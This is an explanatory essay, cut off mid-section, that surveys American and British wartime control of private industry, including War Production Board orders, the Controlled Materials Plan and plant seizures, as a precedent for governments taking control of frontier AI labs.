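# Wartime control of private industry as a precedent for taking control of AI labs

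## What it means for a state to take control of a company

A government takes control of a company when it imposes decisions that the owners would otherwise make: what to produce, for whom, from which materials and under whose management. The United States and Britain did this to thousands of firms in the two world wars and the Korean War. Officials told factories which orders to fill first, divided scarce metals among them, occupied plants, ran railroads and coal mines, and sometimes took the companies' shares. Most of the American firms returned to ordinary private business afterwards. These episodes are the obvious precedent for taking control of a frontier AI lab, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models.

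The question is a practical one in 2026. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic (Axios, *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, 2026). The 1950 law lets the president impose priority orders and allocations for national defense. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies (Cappelletti, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI*, 2026). By then, President Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had both spoken favorably of a smaller or vaguer public stake (Cappelletti and Kim, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*, 2026).

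### Four degrees of control

Hanna's *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917-2009* uses "nationalization" for any clear shift in ownership or control. That definition covers both the railroads, which the government held for 19 days in the winter of 1943–44, and a chemical company whose shares it kept until 1965. Those are very different events to an owner, so it helps to separate four degrees of control: compulsory orders, allocation of inputs, possession and operation, and ownership.

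Under a compulsory order, a company must accept government-backed work, known as a priority order or rated order, and fill it before its other business. The owner can't refuse or delay these orders, but keeps the plant, the management and the profit. The Office of Production Management's *Report on Allocations and Priorities of War Materials* (1942), from the agency that preceded the War Production Board (WPB), gives the ranking in force around the time of Pearl Harbor. Military items were rated A-1 and farm machinery between A-6 and A-10, so a mill with orders for both had to fill the military order first.

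Ranking stops helping once the top-ranked claims alone exceed the supply. Under allocation, the government divides the scarce input itself, and a firm without an allotment cannot produce, however many customers it has. The owner still runs the business but no longer decides how large it will be. By July 1943, officials were dividing steel, copper and aluminum every quarter among fourteen "claimant agencies", including the War and Navy departments and the Office of Civilian Supply. Each agency passed its share down to prime contractors, and they passed allotments to subcontractors (U.S. Naval Institute, 1943). Officials could also deliberately shrink an industry. The Office of Production Management noted that one limitation order cut automobile output to half of the previous year's.

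In possession and operation, commonly called seizure, the government takes over running a business, usually temporarily, while the owners keep title and the expectation of regaining control. On August 29, 1944, *Executive Order 9473* (Roosevelt, 1944) authorized the Secretary of War to possess and operate International Nickel's plants around Huntington, West Virginia. The Secretary had to give them up within sixty days of finding that production had regained its earlier efficiency. Seizure could also leave existing managers in place. In July 1945, *Executive Order 9593* (Truman Library) instructed the Secretary to let them carry on "to the maximum degree possible".

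Ownership is nationalization in the strict sense, in which title passes to the state. The former owners lose the company permanently and keep at most a claim to payment. During the Second World War, the US government took over 17 American subsidiaries of companies in enemy countries, by Hanna's count. One was the chemical company General Aniline & Film, which the government held until 1965 with 98% of the shares.

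Some cases fall between categories. When the War Department took over the gunmaker Smith & Wesson in 1918, the company remained private in name, but it transferred title to all its property to the government and could earn only one dollar in profit. John Ohly, who wrote a government study of the seizures, called the arrangement "a dummy corporation in every sense of the word" (quoted in Hanna).

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* sets out a similar range for AI, with formal seizure at the extreme and compute licensing and priority access well short of it. It treats authority over whether a new model may be released to the public as the central power. The closest wartime equivalent is the limitation order, but the resemblance is loose because officials cut car production to save metal, not because they thought cars were dangerous.

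### What a frontier AI lab consists of

A steel mill's furnaces, ore and finished steel are all on one site, so a government that controls the site controls most of the business's value. A frontier AI lab has four main parts (compute, model weights, staff and customers), and they are rarely in one place or even under one company's control.

Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run the models. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, equivalent to roughly 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Yet OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind's parent owns a very large number of chips, but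 DeepMind shares them with Google's other businesses and its cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute.

Anthropic rents its computers, which are not at its San Francisco headquarters, so a government that took over the company would acquire rental contracts and the obligation to pay for them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Some of these contracts are easy to end. According to a SpaceX share filing that Willison (2026) quotes, SpaceX has rented data-center capacity to Anthropic since May 2026 for a price that rises to $1.25 billion a month, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. A provider with such a contract could end it if it objected to the takeover,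 unless the government compelled it to continue.

A trained model's weights are a file of learned numbers, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. A government that seized a wartime plant necessarily deprived the owner of it, whereas a government could copy a lab's weights and let the lab keep using the original. But a government that wants exclusive control can never be quite sure that it has the only copy.

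A government that takes control of a company also needs people who know how to run it. In the First World War the government seized two firms, Liberty Ordnance and Mosler Safe, that would not or could not produce at a reasonable price, and had other private companies run the plants under contract. That works when many companies can do the job, but the only ones that know how to run a frontier lab are its few direct rivals. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalized lab in China could fall behind if it lost its best researchers, even with privileged access to state compute. No government has yet seized a frontier lab, so this is a guess, though a reasonable one. Coal miners also went on strike against their government operators in wartime, but they usually meant to return to the same pit, while a researcher who resigns may go to a competitor.

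A steel mill sells mostly to other firms, many of which can wait a month for steel. OpenAI serves around one billion people continuously, using chips that it could otherwise use for research. In 2025, about half of its compute went to research and training and half to running models for users, according to Epoch AI. An official who diverted a large share of that compute to government work would slow the research or degrade the product, and a great many voters would notice a worse product the same day. Some AI sales also go through other companies. Anthropic, for example, sells through the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

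A company's structure can limit even ownership, which looks like the most complete degree of control. Buying or taking a company's shares normally brings the power to choose its board. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes a different arrangement, in which a trust with no financial interest in the company generally elects a majority of the directors. A single special share, held by an entity that the founders control, carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. A government with half of the ordinary shares would have a claim on a great deal of money and could still lose every vote. A compulsory order might give it more control than the shares would on a narrow matter, such as whose job runs first.

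### Timeline, 1917 to 1952

Britain and the United States used many of the same tools in wartime but took different approaches afterwards. The American government nearly always returned seized companies to their owners. In Britain, a Labour government elected in 1945 bought out the coal mines, the railways and the steel companies. The WPB, which directed American industrial production for most of the Second World War, dissolved in November 1945, and a Civilian Production Administration took over its remaining work, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher.

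| Date | Country | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1917 | Britain | Government control of coal mines, which began in South Wales in late 1916, extends to the whole country |
| December 1917 | US | President Wilson takes control of the railroads |
| July 1918 | US | Wilson takes over the telegraph and telephone systems |
| 1919–1920 | US | The wire networks (1919) and the railroads (1920) return to their owners |
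| 1921 | Britain | Coal mines and railways return to their owners |
| August 1939 | Britain | Parliament passes the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act, the basis for the Defence Regulations |
| May 1940 | Britain | A second Act extends those powers to all persons and property |
| June 1941 | US | The Army seizes North American Aviation's California plant during a strike |
| January 1942 | US | The WPB begins work |
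| March 1943 | Britain | The government takes over the shares of Short Brothers, an aircraft maker |
| May 1943 | US | The Interior Department takes possession of about 3,300 coal mines |
| June 1943 | US | Congress passes the War Labor Disputes Act, which authorizes plant seizures |
| April 1944 | US | The government seizes the Chicago premises of Montgomery Ward, a retailer |
| November 1945 | US | The WPB dissolves |
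| January 1947 | Britain | Coal mines pass into public ownership |
| January 1948 | Britain | Railways pass into public ownership |
| September 1950 | US | Congress passes the Defense Production Act |
| February 1951 | Britain | The main steel companies pass into public ownership |
| April 1952 | US | President Truman orders the seizure of the steel mills |
| June 1952 | US | The Supreme Court rules against the steel seizure |

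### What a precedent can show

Someone who cites one of these events as a precedent may mean that the government had the legal authority to act, that the control worked, or that the public accepted it. People often conflate these claims, but the historical record is good reason to keep them separate.

The US government used seizure in labor disputes more than four dozen times during the Second World War, according to WestExec. But when Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. According to the Court's official summary of the case, no statute authorized him to take the mills, and Congress had declined in 1947 to permit seizure as a way of settling labor disputes. The 1943 Act had granted seizure power only for the war, which had ended.

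Montgomery Ward is nearly the opposite case. In April 1944 soldiers carried its chief executive out of the building, and the outcry was greater than over any other seizure of the war, according to WestExec. But when the company sued over a later seizure of its stores, it lost in the appeals court, Hanna reports.

Congress clearly authorized the telephone takeover of 1918, and the companies welcomed it because they expected to be paid well. But service was poor, the operators went on strike, and organized labor turned against public control. It is hard to say how much of this counts against government operation itself. Hanna writes that opponents blamed mismanagement at the Post Office, while supporters blamed a surge in demand when wartime shortages kept the network from growing.

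Legal authority is the easiest of these to check for an AI lab, because it depends on current statutes and hardly at all on wartime precedent. Whether control would work is much harder to judge from the wartime cases. Most of the Second World War seizures were meant to end strikes at plants whose managers knew how to run them and were mostly willing to continue. Those seizures are weak evidence about a lab whose leaders have themselves refused the government. In fewer cases, management was defiant. For example, Roosevelt seized the S.A. Woods Machine Company, a Massachusetts arms maker, in 1942 after it rejected an order from the National War Labor Board, which settled wartime labor disputes.

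## Directing production by order: the War Production Board

Few companies defied the government as S.A. Woods did. The United States directed most of its war economy through compulsory orders and allocations, and from January 1942 the War Production Board issued most of them.

### The board and its powers

Roosevelt arrived at the WPB by trial and error. Gropman, in *Industrial Mobilization*, counts four mobilization agencies that failed before Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The first lasted from August to November 1939. The second, an advisory commission set up in May 1940, had seven members but no leader and no authority. The Office of Production Management followed in January 1941 with two heads, William Knudsen of General Motors and the union leader Sidney Hillman, and it never controlled civilian production. In August 1941 Roosevelt added a Supply Priorities and Allocations Board. Landon-Lane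 and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, point out that this made Knudsen and Donald Nelson, the new board's executive director, each other's superior. Nelson had to carry out the decisions of the board, on which Knudsen sat, and he did so by giving orders to Knudsen's agency.

Roosevelt ended this arrangement with an executive order on January 16, 1942. He gave the WPB his powers over industrial production, raw materials, priorities, allocations and rationing, and put Nelson, formerly the chief merchandising executive of the retailer Sears, in charge of all of them. The board's other members only advised him.

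Congress had granted these powers in stages. A law of June 1940 let the president put Army and Navy orders ahead of private ones. An amendment of May 1941 also let him allocate any material that defense work had made scarce. In March 1942 the Second War Powers Act extended this power to facilities and made willful disobedience a crime. According to Gropman, the board could also compel any producer to accept a war order and requisition property that the war effort needed.

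Nelson had the power to take over military buying, but he left the contracts with the Army, the Navy and the other agencies that already placed them. *Defensive War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's official history of the wartime agencies, says he thought a takeover would slow production that had already reached $2.2 billion a month. As a result, the board controlled the supply of materials while other agencies, with almost unlimited money, decided how much to order. A Senate committee under Harry Truman later traced many of Nelson's difficulties to this choice, and the events of 1942 mostly support that conclusion.

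### Why a high rating came to mean little

The War Production Board inherited the preference ratings that ranked priority orders. The ratings began as three letters, A, B and C, each with ten numbered grades. The Army-Navy Munitions Board rated the military contracts. A contractor could then pass its rating on to its suppliers for any material it judged necessary.

Priority ratings worked while military orders were a small part of the economy. Then Congress appropriated almost $100 billion within six months, and the buying agencies placed more than $100 billion of contracts in the first half of 1942, which *Defensive War* says was more than the economy had produced in its best previous year. Officials had a strong incentive to give every contract the top rating, because doing so had no downside for them and protected them from blame if a delivery was late. In November 1941 they had already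 split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and they later added AA and AAA above those. The new grades changed which orders were filled first but didn't increase the supply of steel.

A rating also had no expiry date and was not tied to a fixed quantity of material. A WPB committee divided each quarter's metal among the agencies, but the officials who issued ratings did not keep within its totals. Firms with military contracts ended up with rights to more material than existed, and people at the time called a rating a "hunting license". A manufacturer with more top-rated orders than it could fill had to take them by date. *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the same official history, notes that the Navy might therefore receive electrical equipment for ships a year from launching while the Army waited with an urgent job. It also records that scores of production lines, perhaps hundreds,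 stopped briefly in the summer and fall of 1942 when materials ran out.

Some of the waste was harder to undo than a stopped production line. Locomotive plants switched to making tanks when the country needed locomotives more, and the government paid for new factories that it could not supply with workers or raw materials.

### Stopping civilian production

Prohibitions were cruder than ratings but worked better. During the war the board issued about 400 materials orders, which banned the use of scarce materials in particular products, such as chrome in car trim and baby carriages. It also issued about 350 limitation orders, which restricted or banned the product itself except on military contracts. The board issued most of both kinds in 1942.

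The largest target was the car industry, which directly employed more than 500,000 people. It used 80% of the country's rubber, 75% of its plate glass and 13% of its copper, by Gropman's figures. In July 1941 Leon Henderson, who ran the price-control agency, ordered a cut in future car production. The Office of Production Management disputed his authority. Many of its staff were industrialists who wanted to supply the civilian market. In August Roosevelt gave the power to that office instead. Cuts followed, but production continued until after Pearl Harbor. One of Nelson's first orders at the WPB ended it, and the last car left the line on February 10, 1942.

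The companies then turned to weapons. During the war they made 80% of the country's tanks and tank parts, more than half of its aircraft engines and about a fifth of all its munitions. The government achieved this without taking over the car companies. Gropman (1996) writes in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* that before the war industry preferred civilian work to government work, and the limitation orders removed that choice. The government also deliberately paid generous prices for military contracts. Gropman quotes Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, who thought that in a capitalist country "you've got to let business make money out of the process". Corporate profits after taxes rose about 40% between 1939 and 1942, according to Landon-Lane and Rockoff. The companies would have resisted a ban on cars much more if they had had no well-paid alternative, so the car industry is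 not evidence that orders alone are enough.

### The feasibility dispute

The military had ordered more than the country could make, and no system of ratings could change that. Economists working for the WPB's Planning Committee showed this. Robert Nathan chaired the committee, and Simon Kuznets headed its section for program analysis and research. They estimated what the economy and its labor force could produce, then compared the total with what the services had ordered.

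In January 1942 the programs for that year totaled about $60 billion, while the estimated limit on industry's output was about $40 billion. Industry beat the estimate by 10% but still fell far short of the programs. The Planning Committee reported the problem in March, but the orders continued. By October the programs for 1943 totaled $115 billion, and *Full Tide of War* puts the gap for that year at about $45 billion.

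The WPB accepted that high production targets could push people to work harder, but held that impossible ones reduced the output of usable weapons. Factories ran ahead of schedule on the easy parts and fell behind on the hard ones, and both were needed to finish a weapon. In some shipyards the board's reviewers found steel that the yards could not use for 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed escort ships against submarines.

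Officers and civilians also disagreed about who should decide. Officers argued that production had to follow military strategy and they could not share strategy with civilians. In May 1942 General Brehon Somervell, who ran Army supply, proposed putting the WPB and the economy under the Joint Chiefs of Staff. When the economists' full report reached him in September, he reacted with "a snarl of fury", according to HistoryNet. After two weeks of argument the military conceded that its goals "ought not be far in front of estimated maximum production".

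The Army's supply program for 1942 fell from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, roughly what industry delivered that year. The November figure was easier to get right because most of the year's output was already known. But the Army had made most of the cut by the end of May, when the program stood at $38 billion. A key decision on the size of the armed forces also followed the dispute, according to *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001).

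### The Controlled Materials Plan

The board had already tried one replacement for ratings. Under the Production Requirements Plan, each plant reported its orders, stocks and needs to Washington, and officials told it how much of each metal it could buy. The board made the plan compulsory for the metal industries in June 1942, covering some 30,000 plants according to *Defensive War*. *Full Tide of War* instead says it applied to some 10,000 larger contractors from October. Critics objected that component makers seldom knew which weapons their parts went into, and warned that one lost form could close a plant making a vital part for a bombsight.

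In September 1942 Nelson put Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had run the Army-Navy Munitions Board, in charge of materials. Eberstadt announced the Controlled Materials Plan on November 2. It took partial effect in April 1943 and became compulsory in July. The plan rationed only steel, copper and aluminum. Nearly every weapon needed at least one of them, so officials expected that controlling them would steer the rest of the economy, much as control of chips might steer AI development. Other materials stayed under the rating system.

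The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) named seven claimant agencies, a list that had doubled by the following summer. The plan worked in this order:

1. Contractors drew up a bill of materials for each product, which listed the metal in one finished unit, including scrap and the parts they bought from other firms.
2. Each claimant agency used these bills to estimate the metal that its programs needed, and sent the total to the WPB.
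3. The board's Requirements Committee compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
4. The agency cut its programs to fit and divided its allotment among its prime contractors.
5. Each prime contractor kept what it needed for its own work and passed the rest to its subcontractors, who did the same with theirs.
6. Each firm put an allotment number, in effect a ration ticket, on its order to the mill, and the mill reported its shipments to the WPB.

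Some manufacturers sold standard products to many customers, so no single agency could represent them. They got their allotments directly from the board.

Suppose the mills expect to ship 100,000 tons of steel in a quarter, and three agencies together ask for 130,000.

| Agency (illustrative) | Tons requested | Tons allotted |
|---|---|---|
| War Department | 60,000 | 46,000 |
| Navy Department | 45,000 | 36,000 |
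| Office of Civilian Supply | 25,000 | 18,000 |
| Total | 130,000 | 100,000 |

The War Department had planned 800 tanks at 25 tons of steel each, or 20,000 tons. It now gives its tank maker 15,000 tons, enough for 600 tanks. Of the 25 tons in each tank, the tank maker uses 15, the transmission maker 6 and the track maker 4. The tank maker therefore keeps 9,000 tons and passes 3,600 to the transmission maker and 2,400 to the track maker.

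Under the rating system, all 800 tanks could have carried a top rating, and the shortage would have appeared only when steel failed to arrive. Here the War Department knows of the shortage at the start and plans a smaller program, deciding for itself whether to give up tanks or trucks. But if it receives only enough copper for 500 tanks, it cannot use 2,500 tons of its steel that quarter, so the committee tried to give each agency metals in the proportions it needed.

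The real requests were about as inflated as those in the example. Landon-Lane and Rockoff report that the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel for the last quarter of 1943, 27.5% more than the estimated supply. The board allotted about 85% of that amount, which was still more than the mills expected to produce. It may have done this to keep pressure on the mills.

The plan did not solve the shortage of components. A shipyard could have all its steel and still wait for valves or motors. In February 1943 the board issued a scheduling order for these parts. Buyers of the most critical components first needed the board's approval, and the board could choose which plant would make them. It could also move orders from an overloaded plant to one with spare capacity. This went well beyond rationing metal, because the board was now making decisions for these manufacturers that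 belong to a factory's own managers.

### Executives on a dollar a year

The board needed people who understood industry, and most of them worked for the companies it regulated. Many joined as "dollar-a-year men", executives who took a dollar a year from the government while their companies kept paying their salaries. This created a conflict of interest, because an official paid by a refrigerator company might be slow to stop refrigerator production.

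Truman's committee criticized the practice in January 1942. Nelson replied two weeks later that he could not organize war production without these men. He promised that none of them would make decisions involving his own company, and that nobody would come directly from an industry to head the division that dealt with it. The second rule left many divisions under men who knew little about the industry they oversaw.

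Nelson's rule also did little about interests shared by firms in an industry, such as delaying conversion to war work. On March 14, 1942, Guthrie, a businessman on the board's staff, resigned, partly over the slow conversion of the refrigerator, radio, carpet and other industries. The resignation caused a public stir. The board then issued limitation orders in quick succession, and many of the executives who had favored business as usual left. The rule had already been in force for weeks, so publicity seems to have done more than the rule.

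The board also set up more than 750 industry advisory committees. Their members paid their own expenses and received no confidential information, and the board excluded paid employees of trade associations. Small firms still had little voice, and representatives of distant small businesses were generally absent. By December 1942 the 100 largest contractors had received 71% of all war contracts by value. The historian Paul Koistinen argues that Nelson should have been tougher with both the industrialists and the military, and should have given labor and small business a real say. Gropman reports that many other writers agree about the industrialists and the military, but not about labor and small business.

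### Penalties and public factories

Anyone who cheated under the Controlled Materials Plan risked a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both. The board rarely went to court. Its lawyers won a few test cases, and officials otherwise relied on persuasion and administrative penalties, with hearings before compliance commissioners. An Appeals Division heard firms that claimed unusual hardship, and Nelson's policy was never to overrule its decisions. *Defensive War* attributes the low level of disobedience partly to this appeals process and partly to most industrialists' willingness to cooperate. Manufacturers also had to obey to get materials, since they could not buy steel, copper or aluminum without an allotment. If a company still refused a war order, the government could seize its plant.

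Orders worked on existing factories but were much less useful for getting new ones built, because a company that put up a plant for wartime demand might have no customers when the war ended. In 1940 the government let firms write off new munitions plants against tax over five years. After Pearl Harbor it paid for most factory construction itself. Dodge and Sitaraman (2026) write in *Public Factories* that the government built and owned the "vast majority" of the new industrial plants that mobilization required.

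Private companies ran many of these plants under contract while the government owned them, an arrangement known as government-owned, contractor-operated. Unlike seizure, this takes nothing from an owner, and the contractor agrees to the terms. Such terms could speed expansion. Critics had blamed Alcoa, the aluminum company, for expanding too slowly up to 1941. Then the Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency that financed factories, offered it contracts with substantial profits and little risk. Alcoa started building, and production tripled between 1941 and 1943, Landon-Lane and Rockoff report.

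The state owned much of the new capacity, but most war production came from civilian industries that had converted.

### How much credit the board deserves

In constant prices, American munitions production rose from $8.5 billion in 1941 to $31.6 billion in 1942, $56.4 billion in 1943 and $61.3 billion in 1944. About $43.5 billion of the 1944 total was combat munitions, more than one and a half times what the Axis countries produced that year, according to the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945). American factories built almost 300,000 aircraft between 1940 and 1945 (*The Army Air Forces in World War II*) and nearly 88,000 tanks (*Acquisition in World War II*).

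Many historians give the Controlled Materials Plan much of the credit. The most influential, Eliot Janeway, wrote in 1951 that it "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower", and pointed to the jump in production between 1942 and 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff, who include an earlier book by Rockoff in the "mistaken majority", checked this claim against monthly figures. By July 1943, when the plan became compulsory, munitions production had already reached 86% of its wartime peak, and copper production had peaked in June. In statistical tests, growth in most kinds of munitions sped up around January 1942 and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944, but did not generally speed up when the plan began.

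Landon-Lane and Rockoff also found that firms did not use all their ration tickets. In the third quarter of 1943, the agencies passed on only about 93% of the carbon steel that the board had allotted to them. People rarely waste tickets for something scarce, so the shortage was probably mild by then. Firms might have adjusted as soon as Eberstadt announced the plan in November 1942, months before it took effect. Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue against this because few firms trusted the board by then, and news of future rationing would have encouraged them to hoard. Their argument is plausible, though they offer little direct evidence of how firms behaved in those months. They allow that the plan may have made some industries slightly more efficient, but the case that it caused the production boom looks very weak.

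This is weaker evidence against the board as a whole. Output began growing faster in the month Nelson took over, shortly before car production ended. But that was also the first full month after Pearl Harbor, and huge appropriations soon followed, so we can't tell from the timing how much was due to the board's orders rather than the money or the war itself. Gropman doubts that the output was a "miracle", given the country's raw materials, its skilled workers and the two oceans that kept bombers away. He thinks better management could have produced more weapons sooner.

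Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the mobilization to the California gold rush, because people went wherever the government's price made it worth their while. The comparison fits Alcoa well but the car companies less well, because they already had a profitable business and largely stayed in it until the government ordered them to stop.

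## Seizing plants, 1941 to 1945

A company that refused a war order could lose control of its plant, but most wartime seizures began with a labor dispute. Either union members refused to work, or a company refused to accept a government board's decision on wages or union rights. The government then took over the plant to restart it or to enforce the board's decision.

### How many seizures, and who had refused

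The War Department, which ran the Army, carried out about half of the seizures. The Navy and the Commerce and Interior Departments carried out others. In *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (1959), Fairchild and Grossman count 25 War Department seizures between November 1943 and July 1945, which implies about 50 by all agencies in those 21 months, or more than two a month. They also describe four earlier War Department seizures. Much of their account comes from a manuscript by John Ohly, who dealt with labor disputes at the War Department during the war. The Army later published the manuscript as *Industrialists in Olive Drab* (1999).

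In his opinion in the 1952 steel case, Justice Felix Frankfurter counted twelve seizures by Roosevelt before June 1943. John Blackman's 1967 study covers a longer period and lists 71 presidential seizures in labor disputes. These counts are a poor measure of scale because one order could cover many workplaces. *Executive Order 9496* (The American Presidency Project) covered eight companies around Toledo, Ohio, in November 1944, and the coal seizure of 1943 covered thousands of mines.

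The War Department proposed only 11 of its 25 seizures. It agreed to 4 that other agencies proposed and unsuccessfully opposed the other 10. It resisted seizing leather tanneries around Salem, Massachusetts, textile mills in Fall River, and the retailer Montgomery Ward, none of which mattered much to the Army. Ohly wrote of the tanneries in a December 1943 memo that "the government doesn't care about the production of these plants as such". The aim of these seizures was to enforce the ban on wartime strikes and the decisions of the National War Labor Board.

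| Company | Main business | Side that refused | Length of government control |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American Aviation (1941) | Military aircraft | Union | Three weeks |
| Air Associates (1941) | Aircraft parts | Management | Almost nine weeks |
| S. A. Woods (1942) | Shells and woodworking machinery | Management | Three years |
| Salem tanneries (1943) | Leather for civilian goods | Union | A few weeks |
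| Montgomery Ward (April 1944) | Retail and mail order | Management | Under two weeks |
| Montgomery Ward (December 1944) | Retail and mail order | Management | Almost ten months |

The table probably overrepresents defiant managers, because their cases lasted longer and attracted more attention. Fairchild and Grossman report that the company cooperated in most seizures, which suggests that unions were more often the side that had refused. This inference is rough, because a company could reject a wage order and still cooperate once the Army arrived.

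### The legal basis

In 1940 Congress gave the president a narrow power to seize plants. Section 9 of the Selective Training and Service Act, the law that set up the draft, let him place compulsory orders with a factory and take possession if the owner did not comply. It was much less clear that he could use this power when an owner was willing to produce but the workers were on strike.

Fairchild and Grossman cite the 1940 law as the authority for the 1941 seizure of Air Associates, but Frankfurter found that existing law supported only three of Roosevelt's twelve early seizures. Six more came after Congress had declared war, which gave the president a better claim to wartime powers. The remaining three, between June and December 1941, had neither basis. Frankfurter's reading seems the better one. In June 1941 Senator Tom Connally proposed an amendment expressly allowing the president to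 seize a defense plant closed by a strike, which he would have had little reason to do if the law had already been clear. When Roosevelt seized S. A. Woods, he opened *Executive Order 9225* (1942) by citing "the Constitution and laws of the United States" without naming a statute.

Congress settled the question on June 25, 1943, after a series of coal strikes, with the War Labor Disputes Act, also known as the Smith-Connally Act. It extended section 9 to any plant, mine or facility equipped to produce things that the war effort might require or find useful. The president had to investigate and then proclaim three findings:

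- A strike or other labor disturbance had interrupted the plant's operation.
- The interruption would unduly delay the war effort.
- Seizure was necessary to keep the plant operating.

This Act set the sixty-day deadline in orders such as the one for International Nickel, and it allowed no new seizures after the president proclaimed the end of hostilities.

The Act also required unions to give 30 days' notice of a strike, after which federal officials held a secret ballot of the workers. It made it a crime to strike at a plant the government had already seized.

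Roosevelt vetoed the bill because he thought it would provoke strikes, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*. Congress overrode him the same day. The War Department had opposed such laws since 1941, but changed its mind a week before the vote. By then its leaders no longer believed that unions and companies would cooperate voluntarily.

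Strikes fell at first and then rose again, and there were more in 1944 than in any earlier year on record, so the Act clearly did not prevent strikes in general. The increase fits Roosevelt's prediction, but the cost of living was also rising and workers were tired, so the Act may have contributed little to it.

The Act did put individual seizures on firmer legal ground. Ken-Rad, a maker of radio tubes with about 5,000 employees, rejected a wage order from the War Labor Board and sued after the Army seized its plants in April 1944. It argued that the seizure was invalid because the wage order was invalid. Judge Swinford (1944), in *Ken-Rad Tube & Lamp Corp., Owensboro, Ky. v. Badeau*, held that the wage order's validity did not matter. Ken-Rad had to prove that the president had acted arbitrarily, and it could not. Swinford thought the Constitution would have allowed the seizure even without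 the Act. But the government had an easy case, because Ken-Rad made only war materials.

### From the executive order to the return

From 1942, disputes usually reached the president through the National War Labor Board. Roosevelt set it up that January, after union and business leaders agreed that there should be no strikes or lockouts during the war, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois recounted in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co.* (1945). The board's decisions were not legally binding, so if one side refused to comply, the board could only refer the case to the president, who decided whether to order a seizure.

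The Toledo order is a good example of a seizure order. Roosevelt began with the findings that the Act required. He then directed the Secretary of War to take possession of the plants and operate them, and gave him power to hire staff, sell the products and use the companies' contractual rights. The Secretary had to keep the existing terms of employment and, where possible, the existing managers.

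An officer then went to the plant as the department's representative. At S. A. Woods, the officer was Major Ralph Gow, a production manager before the war. HUB History's *When the US Army Invaded South Boston* describes how he arrived at about 8 p.m. on August 19, 1942, with 200 military police and seven heavy trucks. Gow read out his orders, and soldiers nailed a copy of the executive order to the factory wall, but the night shift kept working.

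The officer also needed the managers' cooperation. They usually agreed, and then ran the plant as the government's agents. The Army left routine grievances to them, but watched how they treated people who had been on strike. Some supervisors saw the Army's presence as a chance for revenge, so officers sometimes insisted on approving any serious punishment during the first few days.

A seized plant could run on the company's money or the government's. At S. A. Woods, the Army began auditing the books at once, the government paid the wages, and officers arranged for bills and invoices to carry Gow's name. Ken-Rad's plants also ran on government funds. Back pay was a problem because taxpayers might have to fund a wage increase that a private company had refused. *Executive Order 9552* (Truman Library) allowed the Army to pay it only out of the seized plants' net operating income.

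The Army tried to stay neutral in the labor dispute, which was difficult because both sides tried to use the seizure. After a strike, managers might want to dismiss union leaders or tighten the factory rules. Where the company had been defiant, the union might want to remove unfriendly supervisors and win new concessions. Officers applied the War Labor Board's existing decisions and told unions to take new demands to the board. Applying those decisions took some judgment, since the board wrote its orders in general terms and expected the two sides to work out the details.

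Before leaving a seized plant, the Army tried to settle outstanding grievances and get the company and union to sign a contract. Its labor officer met union leaders to explain the withdrawal and urge them to keep the peace. Army guidance called for leaving at the end of a shift if the plant had been running on government money, and during a shift if it had been running on the company's.

The Act's sixty-day limit started to run only when the plant had regained its earlier efficiency, so the Act set no final date for leaving a plant where the trouble continued.

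### North American Aviation: a strike before the war

In 1941 North American Aviation made about 20% of the country's military aircraft. The United Automobile Workers won an election to represent the workers at the company's plant in Inglewood, California, and demanded a general wage increase. Talks broke down in late May, and the workers went on strike.

The War Department's general policy was to stay out of labor disputes. One of its officers had intervened successfully at Boeing, but his attempt to mediate a strike at Vultee, another aircraft maker, failed badly in November 1940. After that the department did little more than appeal to both sides. It had started to study how to seize a plant, but its staff wrote up the results only in mid-June, after the Army had taken over the plant at Inglewood. This lack of preparation did little harm. Employment was back to normal within three days,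 and the Army returned the plant after three weeks.

Secretary of War Henry Stimson and others in the administration thought Communists had started some of the worst strikes of 1941 to sabotage the defense effort. Fairchild and Grossman blame "irresponsible" union leaders for the strike at North American, and report only that some people believed the leaders were Communist-inspired. Either way, management had not defied the government and the workers could return to the same jobs, so the North American plant was about the easiest kind to take over, although the country was not yet at war and the legal basis was weak.

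### S. A. Woods: replacing the management

S. A. Woods, by contrast, was in full production when the Army arrived. The union wanted a contract that required union members to remain members while it was in force, sent disputes under the contract to arbitration, and set a procedure for changing production rates. On August 1, 1942, the War Labor Board ordered the company to accept these terms. The company's president, Harry Dodge, refused and invited the government to test the order in court, but the board declined. Union members kept working because the board had promised to have the order enforced.

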